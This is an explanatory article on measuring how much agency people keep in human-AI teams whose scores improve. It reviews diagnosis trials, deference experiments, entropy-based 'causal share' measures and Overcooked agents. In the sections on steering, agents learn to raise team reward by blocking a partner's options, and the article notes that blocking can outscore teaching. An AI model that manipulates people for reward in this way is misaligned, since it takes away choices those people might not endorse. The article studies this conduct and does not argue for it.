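# How to measure the loss of human agency in human-AI teams whose results improve

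## What does it mean to lose agency in a team that is doing better?

In a human-AI team, a person works on a task with an AI system, the AI partner, which affects what the person does. The team score is the measured quality of the joint result, such as accuracy or points, whoever produced it. Human agency here means the person's ability to affect the result through their own informed choices. This is a broad use of the word. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on human-computer interaction, reserves "agency" for forming an intention and "control" for the means of carrying it out, and a person in a team can lose either.

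An AI partner steers its teammate when it changes what that person does, for example by giving open advice, choosing which options the person sees, making one action easier than another, or physically blocking an option. Steering can raise the team's score, but whether it also reduces the person's agency is a separate question, and the tools for answering it are new. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) found no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making, though it was concerned more with groups that decide together, such as governments, than with single teams.

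### Similar gains, different people

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. One group worked without AI. The other group answered, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then revise their answers. A response counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. The AI group got 25.4% correct before seeing the suggestions and 57.5% after. Doctors without AI got 37.2% correct, and GPT-5 alone got 77.1%.

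(The AI group's first answers were oddly weak next to the control group's, given how similar the doctors were. People may put less into a first answer when they know help is coming, or it may be chance. Either way, the 20-point gap between the groups is a safer estimate of the improvement than the 32-point rise within one of them.)

We can't tell from those percentages alone whether the doctors weighed the suggestions or copied them, but Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded what happened to individual answers. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right; the doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of 69 responses that were right at first, one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The doctors passed up many correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying them.

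Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found something close to the opposite. Their participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. People with access to it got 71.0% on the puzzles where it was right, a gain of 25 points and close to the doctors' gain, but only 31.5% where it was wrong. Those who consulted it took its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People consulted it on only about half the puzzles, presumably more often when they were stuck, so these rates may overstate how readily they would follow it elsewhere. But if Shaw and Nave had tested only the accurate chatbot, they would have recorded the improvement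 without learning that participants who consulted it would also accept about four in five wrong answers.

The AI's solo score is one possible reference point, since teams often do better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI pairs typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, but typically beat both when the human was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, gives an example in which people scored 55%, the team 69% and the AI 73%.

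Researchers call a team complementary when it beats both of its members working alone. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, use a strict version in which the team's loss (roughly, its error) must be lower than both the human's and the AI's. This is a good test of whether the pairing is worthwhile, but it does not measure agency well. A team could pass easily even if its software treats the person's guess as one more input and controls when it is used, so that the person has no say over the result. A team in which the person has complete authority would fail if that person overrode good advice for bad reasons.

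Some scales for human control also confuse control with performance. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations by level of human agency, from the AI handling a task alone to complete human involvement. The middle category, "equal partnership", requires the pair to be "outperforming either alone", so a pair that shares every decision evenly but scores slightly below the AI alone does not qualify.

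### The 1,000-case example

In an invented data set, a person works through 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, one of them right. The person answers first, then sees the AI partner's answer, then gives a final answer. When the two agree, the person keeps that answer.

**The 1,000-case example (invented data)**

| Who is right at first | Cases | Human keeps own answer | Human follows the AI | Right final answers |
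|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 640 | they agree | they agree | 640 |
| Only the human | 60 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Only the AI | 260 | 13 | 247 | 247 |
| Neither | 40 | they agree | they agree | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 25 | 295 | 899 |

The human alone is right in 640 + 60 = 700 cases, or 70%. The AI alone is right in 640 + 260 = 900 cases, or 90%. The team is right in 640 + 12 + 247 = 899 cases, or 89.9%. An employer who compared only the human's accuracy with the team's would be pleased with the gain of 19.9 percentage points.

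The example assumes that the person's answer does not affect the AI's, which is not always true of real systems. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a diagnosis trial in which a customised GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of cases where it could see the doctor's answers, its own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not seen them. People can influence the AI as well as be influenced by it, so an experimenter who wants to rule out their influence on the AI has to fix its answer before it sees theirs.

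Now suppose the person behaves differently. Let *a* be the number of cases in which the person rightly sticks to their own answer against the AI, and *b* the number in which they wrongly do so. The number of right final answers is then

640 + *a* + (260 − *b*) = 900 + *a* − *b*.

In the table, *a* is 12 and *b* is 13, which gives 899 correct answers in a thousand cases. Someone who overrides the AI only once, and wrongly, also gets 899. So does someone who keeps their own answer in all 60 cases where only they are right and in 61 of the 260 where only the AI is. That person overrides the AI 121 times and corrects every AI error they had not also made. All three score 89.9% because only the difference between *a* and *b* affects the score.

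Even if we knew *a* and *b*, we would not know why the person kept those 12 right answers. They may have noticed something, or they may just have been stubborn. They may also have wanted to override the AI in another 30 cases but found it too tedious to do in the software.

### What the person can lose

A person can lose their effect on the outcome, which is how far the final answer depends on anything they contributed beyond the AI's output. Someone who accepts every suggestion has no effect in this sense, but they may still have the power to change the outcome if they choose to. For example, a doctor who agrees with the software all week, but could have replaced any of its diagnoses, has that power even though they had no effect.

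People can lose power even when nobody refuses them anything. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux uses the term "agenda control" for an AI system deciding which options reach people, who then never learn what it left out. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that when an AI produces work on someone's behalf, keeping the final choice over whether to use it does not by itself establish control over what the work does. A doctor who can only choose whether to send a drafted referral has less power than one who can also change what it asks for.

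Power is also of limited use without judgement. Everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiment could type any answer they liked, yet most of those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong typed its answer. They did not make a reasoned choice about whether to follow it, which would mean acting on the AI's output when they had reason to think it right and not otherwise. Checking, meaning whether and how often a person looks into the AI's work, is separate from both power and judgement. A careful checker can still be fooled, and someone who never checks can go a long time without harm if the AI seldom errs.

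A person may keep all of this and still object to how the AI partner influenced them. They endorse the influence if they would approve of it after learning of it and thinking it over. This question matters most when the influence changes what the person wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical model of someone who takes advice from an AI, describes lost power as "goals intact and hands tied" and a shift in the person's aims as "hands free and aim moved". The model covers only lost power and leaves shifts in aims to future work, which suggests that lost power is easier to formalise.

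A person can also lose skill, meaning how well they would do the task without the AI. This loss may not show in the team score while the AI is available and correct.

AHA Labs, a research project still at the planning stage, uses different categories: oversight (following how decisions come about), agency (being able to decide without AI) and impact (having one's decisions matter). These are close to the checking, skill and effect on the outcome described above. Separating them seems worthwhile because the remedies differ. For example, a better override button doesn't help a doctor who can no longer read the scan.

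Felt control is a person's report about the other items on the list, and it may be wrong, so it does not belong on the list itself. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes chatbot users with little confidence in their own convictions who often deferred more to the AI and ran a higher risk of going round in circles on a task, even when they felt more capable overall. Boudreaux, in the RAND interview, expects that a real loss of agency could feel like convenience or relief. Felt control is easily confused with agency because questionnaires are the obvious way to ask about agency. Li and Nakahara compute four of their five measures from logs of what the team did, but use standard questionnaires for the fifth, which covers agency, trust and workload. The answers do help show whether experts will keep using a system.

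### When deferring is no loss

A person does not lose agency just by doing what the AI suggested. People ordinarily hand over work, and they can do so without letting the AI lead. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, found that those who wanted the AI to direct an activity also tended to want more automation, while the wish to collaborate with the AI had no independent link with how much automation people wanted. These are stated preferences, so they show only that people distinguish between handing over work and handing over the lead.

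The most useful distinctions come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic need above the environment. Or the person might understand the facts and keep their own values but, short of time, have the AI draft a public comment that fails to express their position.

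Technology usually changes what people do, and on this account the change is disempowering only if it makes their beliefs less accurate or their actions less consistent with their values. Sharma and colleagues likewise hold that whether deference disempowers someone depends on where it leads, both when children defer to parents and when adults choose to cede authority. They add that deference can create potential for harm, especially without informed consent or safeguards. They also accept that people can lose some skills, such as steering by the stars once they have GPS, without losing agency.

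In 85 responses in the kidney trial, doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct suggestion. They were probably deferring to some extent, but their beliefs about the patient became more accurate. By this definition the AI partner made them less disempowered, which seems right. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, and this leaves a gap when it is applied to teams. If a doctor's software files the correct diagnosis and permits no changes, the doctor still believes the truth and the action still fits the doctor's values. Yet the doctor has lost the power to change the result, which will matter when the software is wrong.

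A stronger argument is that a rising score is itself a gain in agency. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. A doctor's goal is the right diagnosis, and doctors with an AI partner reach it more often. Chin and colleagues also hold that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one, so a doctor could stop choosing individual diagnoses and have more control over what matters, the patient's health. Much of this is persuasive, but it assumes that the doctor achieves the goal reliably. Chin and colleagues say control also requires the ability to reset goals and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A doctor who cannot notice the AI's errors has lost part of the sensing, and will keep reaching the right diagnosis only while the AI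 performs well.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should defer by default to an AI system with a well-established advantage, except when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has reasons of their own that the system plausibly did not consider. A stricter view in philosophy, preemptionism, is that if an authority reliably outperforms you, its verdict should replace your own reasons, because mixing them in only lowers your accuracy. Lange thinks this goes too far for AI systems, partly because their success tempts users to assume that the system has already taken into account whatever the user knows.

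In the 1,000-case example, the person does best to follow the AI every time if they know only that it is right 90% of the time and they are right 70%, and cannot tell one disagreement from another. That yields 900 right answers, one more than the team got. The 48 cases in which the person gave up a right answer are harder to judge, because the figures in the table are the same whatever the reason. If the person had only a hunch that felt like every other hunch, following was reasonable, and losing those 48 right answers came with correcting 247 wrong ones. If they had noticed something on the scan that the AI plausibly missed, and let it go because the AI is usually right, they gave up a reasoned choice that was theirs to make.

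## How can an AI partner raise the team's score by steering the human?

In the 1,000-case example, the AI partner only gives answers. An AI partner that shares a kitchen or a document with someone can also change what that person does by moving things, standing in the way or getting to the work first. An agent whose only goal is a higher team score can learn these tactics from recordings of ordinary people, without anyone programming them.

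Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) showed this in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Players cannot send messages, so the AI agent could not tell its partner what to do.

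The researchers changed the scoring so that people who played in the ordinary way would limit the team's score. In one kitchen, a soup scored double if the human delivered it. In others, it scored double if it contained only tomatoes. Under the ordinary rules, every soup scores the same, so someone playing by them has no reason to prefer tomatoes.

### Combining fragments of behaviour

The agent learned by offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recordings, without practice on people. For the first tasks, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in which two people played normally. In another five games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player knowing. Nobody in these games passed a plate to a partner to get them to serve.

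The agent's central calculation is an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*:

Q(*s*, *a*) = reward now + 0.99 × expected Q-value at the next step.

The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The human's reaction matters only because it affects which situation comes next, so the human plays much the same role in the calculation as the stove.

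In one recorded game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player finds a plate nearby, picks it up and serves the soup. Hong and colleagues rescored the old games under the new rules, so the second player's delivery earned double. Training then passes that value backwards from the delivery to picking up the plate, and from there to having a plate within reach. Putting a plate on the counter leads to that same situation, so it gains value too, even if it led to no delivery in the game where it happened.

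Suppose a delivery is worth 40 points and comes 10 steps after the partner picks up the plate. Picking it up is then worth 40 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 36 points. If partners pick up a nearby plate half the time, five steps after the agent puts it down, putting it down is worth about 17 points, ignoring anything else that might follow.

A high Q-value can also be wrong, because the recordings contain little evidence about moves nobody made. The training method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimates for such moves. The agent's tactic therefore combined individual moves that people had already made into a new sequence.

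Ten people then played with the agent and its rivals, for 30 games of 400 steps with each agent in each kitchen. The agent scored higher than agents that imitated either all the recorded players or only the best games, and higher than one trained in a simulator against other programs. In one game, it left a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying and served the soup.

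Hong and colleagues also found that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, and they took this as a sign that coordination was improving. The increase is weak evidence of steering, since any team has to gather ingredients and cook before it can deliver anything.

### Estimating the partner's strategy

In the second set of kitchens, players could get in each other's way. Blocking the onions is useful only if the partner is heading for them, so the agent had to estimate what its partner was trying to do, which Hong and colleagues call the latent strategy.

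A neural network reads the last four situations and produces eight numbers. A second network has to predict the partner's next action from those numbers alone, so they have to summarise how the partner is playing. Nobody labels the strategies. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the numbers between steps.

The Q-value then also depends on the estimated strategy *z*, and is written Q(*s*, *a*, *z*). Blocking has a high value when *z* resembles the strategy of someone going for onions and a low value otherwise. Because the partner's strategy can change in response to the agent, training can also pick up delayed effects. For example, someone who keeps finding the onions blocked may keep choosing tomatoes after the way is clear. In one game, the agent blocked the onions until it estimated that the partner had switched to tomatoes, and then went back to its own work.

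With the same ten people, this agent earned more than an agent without the strategy estimate. It also beat an agent that saw the same history but was not separately trained to summarise the partner's behaviour.

### A partner who cannot be influenced

An agent that scores better with people may be changing what they do, or it may just be a better cook. To rule out the latter, Hong and colleagues paired the agents from the second set of kitchens with a scripted partner that always picked up onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then performed about equally, so the best one had no advantage when its partner could not respond.

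The reasoning is easier to see with invented scores. Suppose agent A earns 120 points with people and agent B earns 90, but both earn 60 with the scripted partner. The gain that depends on having a responsive partner is

(120 − 90) − (60 − 60) = 30 points,

which is all of A's advantage. If A had earned 70 with the scripted partner, 10 of the 30 points would probably have come from A's own cooking.

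More studies should include this comparison, but it does not isolate steering, because a scripted partner is also far more predictable than a person. An agent could do better with people by adapting to them, for instance by doing whatever they have left undone, without changing any of their choices. Hong and colleagues answer that their agent changes its behaviour only when its partner does, and they point again to the rise in reward during the game. Counting how many tomatoes people picked up with each agent would have tested for steering more directly. The paper does not report a scripted comparison for the plate task, where the evidence of steering is mostly the example described above.

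A better control is a simulated partner that plays like a person but does not respond to what the agent seems to be doing. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. Their agent plans its movements around what its partner will infer from them. In their example, a person and an AI need a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, and the person is closer to the hydrant. If the AI heads for the hydrant, the person will see this and fetch the extinguisher, which can be quicker for the team.

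In simulations with a partner that inferred its goal, this agent scored 0.77, while an agent that planned around ordinary human behaviour scored 0.66. When the partner was modelled on recorded human moves and did not infer goals, they scored 0.58 and 0.63 respectively. The first agent's advantage therefore depended on its partner interpreting its movements and responding to them. The first agent also did best of five agents in games with 400 real participants.

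### Teaching and obstruction can earn the same reward

Yu and colleagues' agent steers its partner by making its own plans easier to understand, so the partner is better informed. Leaving a plate within reach gives the partner another option, while blocking the onions takes one away. Empowerment, a measure of how much a person's choices can affect what happens next, would probably reflect the difference between adding and removing an option. The team score does not reflect it because it counts only soups.

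Suppose an agent can get its human partner to make a tomato soup worth 40 points in two ways. Teaching the partner that tomato soups earn double points would produce the soup in 20 steps, and blocking the onions would produce it in 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, teaching is worth 40 × 0.99²⁰, or about 33, and blocking is worth about 36, so the agent blocks. If both took 10 steps, they would be worth the same, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. A person who had learned about the tomatoes could use that knowledge in the next game with a different partner, but the agent's reward includes only the current game.

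Hong and colleagues write that agents that know something people don't can coach them, but agents that lack knowledge, especially of human values, can make people do worse by steering them towards the wrong objective. They give recommender systems as an example and say that a crucial next step is to give agents proper uncertainty. That would help when the objective is wrong, but it would do less about how the agent influences people. An agent can be right that tomatoes are worth double and still get them by standing in its partner's way, which the partner might not endorse.

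### Holding out for a better plan

Hong and colleagues let their agent find its own tactics, whereas in earlier work on robots, researchers chose the tactic and studied how people responded. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, had people carry a simulated table through a door with a robot. The job went better if the robot faced the door, because its forward sensor could then detect the door. The researchers started the table at an angle that made the worse position look closer, and analysed only people who preferred that position. Participants clicked a button to turn the table, and if the robot tried to turn it the other way, the table did not move.

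The robot begins by turning towards the better position. As it does so, it estimates the person's adaptability, α, the probability that they will switch to the robot's plan. In a simplified version, α might be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, all equally likely at first. A person refuses to switch with probability 1 − α, so after one refusal the five probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then to about 0.17 after a second refusal. Once the robot's estimate is low enough, it follows the person's plan.

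People can therefore keep their plan, but only if they are stubborn. With this robot, 57% of participants switched to the better position, compared with 26% of those whose robot had first learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, and everyone working with it switched because they could not finish otherwise. Participants found the robot that could yield more trustworthy than the one that never did, but they were not significantly more satisfied with it.

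The robot gave no reasons, and people made up their own. One guessed that it "was probably unable to move backwards". Someone who yields to the robot because of that belief adopts the better plan without learning why it is better, and would have to be steered again next time.

"Better" here also means whatever the designers have specified. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants used a joystick to direct a robotic arm that was clearing two bottles from a table. They chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then set the other one as optimal. This was meant to stand in for a real reason, such as one bottle being heavier, but participants could not see any such reason. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that, in this line of work, teams performed better when the robot could guide people than when only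 the robot adapted, and people trusted it about as much.

### Giving the robot authority

A robot with the authority to assign work can steer people without out-waiting them. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), 24 people each assembled a Lego model three times with a robot and a human assistant, with a different arrangement each time for deciding who did what. The robot always set the order of the tasks.

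**Average times in seconds, from Gombolay and colleagues**

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| The participant chose their own; the robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

The team saved 347 seconds when the robot assigned everything, and 285 of those came from planning. So about four fifths of the improvement came from the person no longer spending time on the decision. (They might have become faster planners with practice, which would shrink the difference.)

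Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues preferred to let the robot assign all the tasks, though the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the decision. One participant called comparing times and planning for three agents "a headache". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." When participants had a say, they gave themselves more work than the robot would have given them, either because they liked the work or because they were bad at planning around a robot.

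The participants' preference for the robot's schedule is a good reason not to treat every loss of authority as a harm. Still, these were short sessions with Lego, and the participants' jobs did not depend on the schedule. Some of them suggested that the robot assign the tasks and let people override it. That would probably save most of the planning time while leaving people the power to change the result.

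### Language models as teammates

An AI partner that can talk can also steer people through its manner. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion. Some groups included AI teammates instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Participants did not know that any teammate might be an AI, and they identified the AI teammates only 30.8% of the time.

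Groups of two people and one contrarian AI had worse discussions than all-human groups, and the people in them felt less safe speaking up. A supportive AI in the same position improved the discussion. But one task, ranking items by their usefulness for surviving a winter crash, had an expert answer. On that task, people who had talked with one contrarian AI improved more between their first and second solo attempts than people in all-human groups. If developers chose an AI teammate by that improvement alone, they would pick the contrarian over the all-human discussion, even though people felt less safe speaking up with it.

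*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which concerns how an AI partner changes the work itself. Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to make adverts for a think tank, either in human pairs or with an AI agent. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. It could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an advert. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to act or wait.

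People with an AI partner produced 50% more adverts per worker in the 40 minutes than people with a human partner. Because a human pair has two workers, the human-AI teams produced about a quarter fewer adverts per team. Raters preferred the human-AI teams' text and the human pairs' images. The human-AI teams' adverts were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the results do not show how much the AI added to what one person could do.

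The humans' work changed more clearly than the results did. People with an AI partner made 62% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 62% more messages, which were more often about the task and less often social. The AI did 58% of the text work, while a partner in a human pair does, by definition, 50% on average. Ju and Aral describe this as a shift from doing the work to delegating it. People who delegated more to the AI tended to produce better text, but also adverts that were more like everyone else's.

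Edit counts measure control imperfectly, because someone who dictates a headline may affect the advert more than someone who types half of it and changes nothing important. So 62% fewer edits does not necessarily mean 62% less control. Some of the shift also looks deliberate, since participants who realised that their partner was an AI delegated more than those who did not. They also made slightly more edits of their own, which Ju and Aral think may reflect closer oversight.

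However, the agent could act without being asked, so it may sometimes have written the text before the person had decided what to say. Ju and Aral attributed text to the AI when more than ten characters appeared at once. This measure doesn't distinguish a headline that the AI typed on the person's instructions from one that it wrote unprompted and the person kept.

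## How much of the result is still the human's doing?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures the human's contribution from the final action, whereas Ju and Aral counted a person's edits. Douer and Meyer calculate how well someone could predict that action from the automation's output alone, and attribute to the human whatever remains unpredictable. They call this the human's causal responsibility, but "causal share" is a less misleading name because the measure involves no judgement about blame.

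### Calculating the causal share

The calculation uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a result is. If the result *Z* takes each possible value *z* with probability *p*(*z*), its entropy is

H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 97.5% of the time has an entropy of only 0.17 bits, because anyone who bets on heads will seldom be wrong. Conditional entropy, H(*Z*|*Y*), is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains once you know *Y*. If *Z* is the final action and *Y* is everything the automation puts out, then

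causal share = H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*).

The share is 0 when the automation's output completely determines the action, and 1 when the two are statistically independent.

In the 1,000-case example, *Y* is the AI's answer and *Z* is the final answer. Suppose the AI gives each of the two possible answers 500 times, and the person departs from each equally often. The final answers then also split evenly, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. The person departs from the AI in 25 cases, or 2.5%, so

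H(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.025 log₂ 0.025 − 0.975 log₂ 0.975 ≈ 0.133 + 0.036 = 0.169,

and the causal share is about 0.17. If the person's first answers had stood, the final answers would have differed from the AI's in 60 + 260 = 320 cases, and the share would have been about 0.90.

The person's share is 0.17 even though they overrode the AI in only 2.5% of cases, because entropy gives rare overrides a lot of weight. The share is therefore not the percentage of cases they decided, and it doesn't measure whether they helped. Of their 25 overrides, 12 were right and 13 were wrong, so the team got one fewer right answer than the AI would have alone.

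**Causal shares for different people in the 1,000-case example (invented data)**

| How the person treats disagreements | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Team score | Causal share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overrides once, wrongly | 0 | 1 | 89.9% | 0.01 |
| As in the original example | 12 | 13 | 89.9% | 0.17 |
| Overrides often | 60 | 61 | 89.9% | 0.53 |
| Overrides only when right | 60 | 0 | 96.0% | 0.33 |
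| Overrides 60 times, always wrongly | 0 | 60 | 84.0% | 0.33 |
| Keeps every first answer | 60 | 260 | 70.0% | 0.90 |

Three of these people have the same team score and very different causal shares, so the measure picks up something that the score misses. But because the formula doesn't include whether an answer is correct, the person who overrides only when right has the same share as the one who makes 60 wrong overrides, although their teams differ by 120 right answers.

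The share also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the AI reports a disease in 100 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor again overrides it 25 times. The share is about 0.21 if every override changes "disease" to "healthy", and about 0.30 if every override changes "healthy" to "disease". Two teams may therefore have different shares only because they see different patients.

### The share of an ideal decision-maker

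Douer and Meyer also calculated what the share would be for a person who used the automation as well as possible. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. The operator and the automation each observe a different property of the object, and neither can identify targets with certainty.

An observer's sensitivity, *d*′, is their ability to tell targets from non-targets. It equals the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target on the property observed. With an unbiased threshold, an observer with a *d*′ of 1 classifies about 69% of objects correctly, and one with a *d*′ of 2.3 about 87%.

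An ideal operator knows how good the automation is, so they need less evidence of their own to engage when it reports a target and more when it reports a non-target. If the automation is much more sensitive than the operator, the operator's own evidence will rarely be strong enough to overturn its classification.

In the model, the human's share is nearly 100% when the automation has less than a third of the human's sensitivity. The share falls below 20% once the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and it is close to zero when the automation is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is between 40% and 60% when both are good and between 60% and 80% when both are poor, because a poor aid adds little to what the person already knows.

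The human's share rises again when the human and the automation weigh errors very differently. When the automation's sensitivity is three times the human's, the human's share is below 10% if their thresholds are similar, but 40% to 50% if one requires evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does. An operator who thinks hitting a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed has good reason to doubt a report of "target", however good the sensors are.

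In the 1,000-case example, the human's 70% accuracy and the AI's 90% correspond to sensitivities of about 1.05 and 2.56, a ratio of 2.4. An ideal person would override the AI about 10 times, rightly in 6 cases and wrongly in 4, if both kinds of error are equally bad and the human's evidence is independent of the AI's and varies in strength as the model assumes. The team would then get 902 answers right, and the person's share would be 0.08. The person in the example had about twice that share, and the team got slightly fewer answers right as a result.

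Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". The person may keep the job title and the authority to override while having almost no effect on the result, and may still be blamed when something goes wrong. This is a strong argument against treating a human signature as proof of human influence. But the model's operator can override any classification, and may still be worth having even if they do so only a few times in a thousand, provided those cases are serious enough.

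### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Real people don't use automation ideally. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students act as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. The researchers controlled how well the students themselves could tell defective items from good ones by changing how much the lengths of the two kinds overlapped.

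Each student inspected 100 items with a weak system and 100 with a strong one. Half of each set was mainly for practice. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two points for accepting a defective one.

**Human share in the inspection task, from Douer and Meyer's first experiment**

| Inspector's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
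|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

With the strong system, the weak inspectors took a far larger share than they should have. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability.

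A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated this condition and found a share of 43%. It also tested a strong system with a threshold so cautious that it marked about 80% of items as defective. The model predicted that weak inspectors would have a much larger share with this system, 73%, and their share was 85%.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98. This doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and a prediction of 12% where the true value is 46% barely lowers it. The model was least accurate where the automation was much better than the person, which is the situation that the warning about empty human roles concerns.

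Students also rated how much they had contributed, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. The correlation is again across six averages, so it is little evidence of whether any one student judged their own share accurately. Weak inspectors rated their contribution at 2.5 out of 7 with the strong system and 4.3 with the weak one. Further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on the share each student had taken. Someone who approved everything from a system they thought poor might therefore overrate their own influence.

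Douer and Meyer relate their results to Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution can comply by adding a person who relies largely on the system's output. If the system is much better than that person, adding them may change very few decisions.

### Changes in role and ability

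The 2018 model treats automation that waits for the human's approval as equivalent to automation that goes ahead unless the human stops it. The human has the same information and the final word in both cases, so an ideal operator would have the same share of the result.

How designers present the automation's role affects how much people contribute to the outcome. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, ran an experiment with 400 participants. Those who supervised automation that made the decisions tended to contribute less than those whose automation only gave advice. An employer could therefore reduce people's influence by relabelling advisory automation as a decision-maker, even if they kept the right to override it.

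The entropy calculation also assumes that the person and the automation behave consistently throughout. If all 25 overrides in the 1,000-case example came in the first 250 cases, the share would be 0.47 for those cases and zero afterwards, but the calculation for the whole period would still give 0.17. To detect a loss of influence, researchers have to calculate the share separately for successive periods. These periods can't be too short, because a single override can then change the share substantially. In a block of 50 cases, a second override raises it from 0.14 to 0.24.

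Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, modeled decisions in which conditions change over time. In their test case, automation needed high sensitivity to influence a person much, and even very sensitive automation was unlikely to move a highly sensitive person from their original position. But small changes in the person's ability, such as from fatigue, could sharply change their causal responsibility. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff".

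The predictions for the factory inspectors give a rough idea of the scale. With the strong system, an ideal inspector has a share of 47% if their sensitivity is 2.3 and 12% if it is 1. If tiredness lowered an inspector's sensitivity from 2.3 to 1, they would lose about three quarters of their share, even though the system and the rules had not changed.

### Agreement, noise and causation

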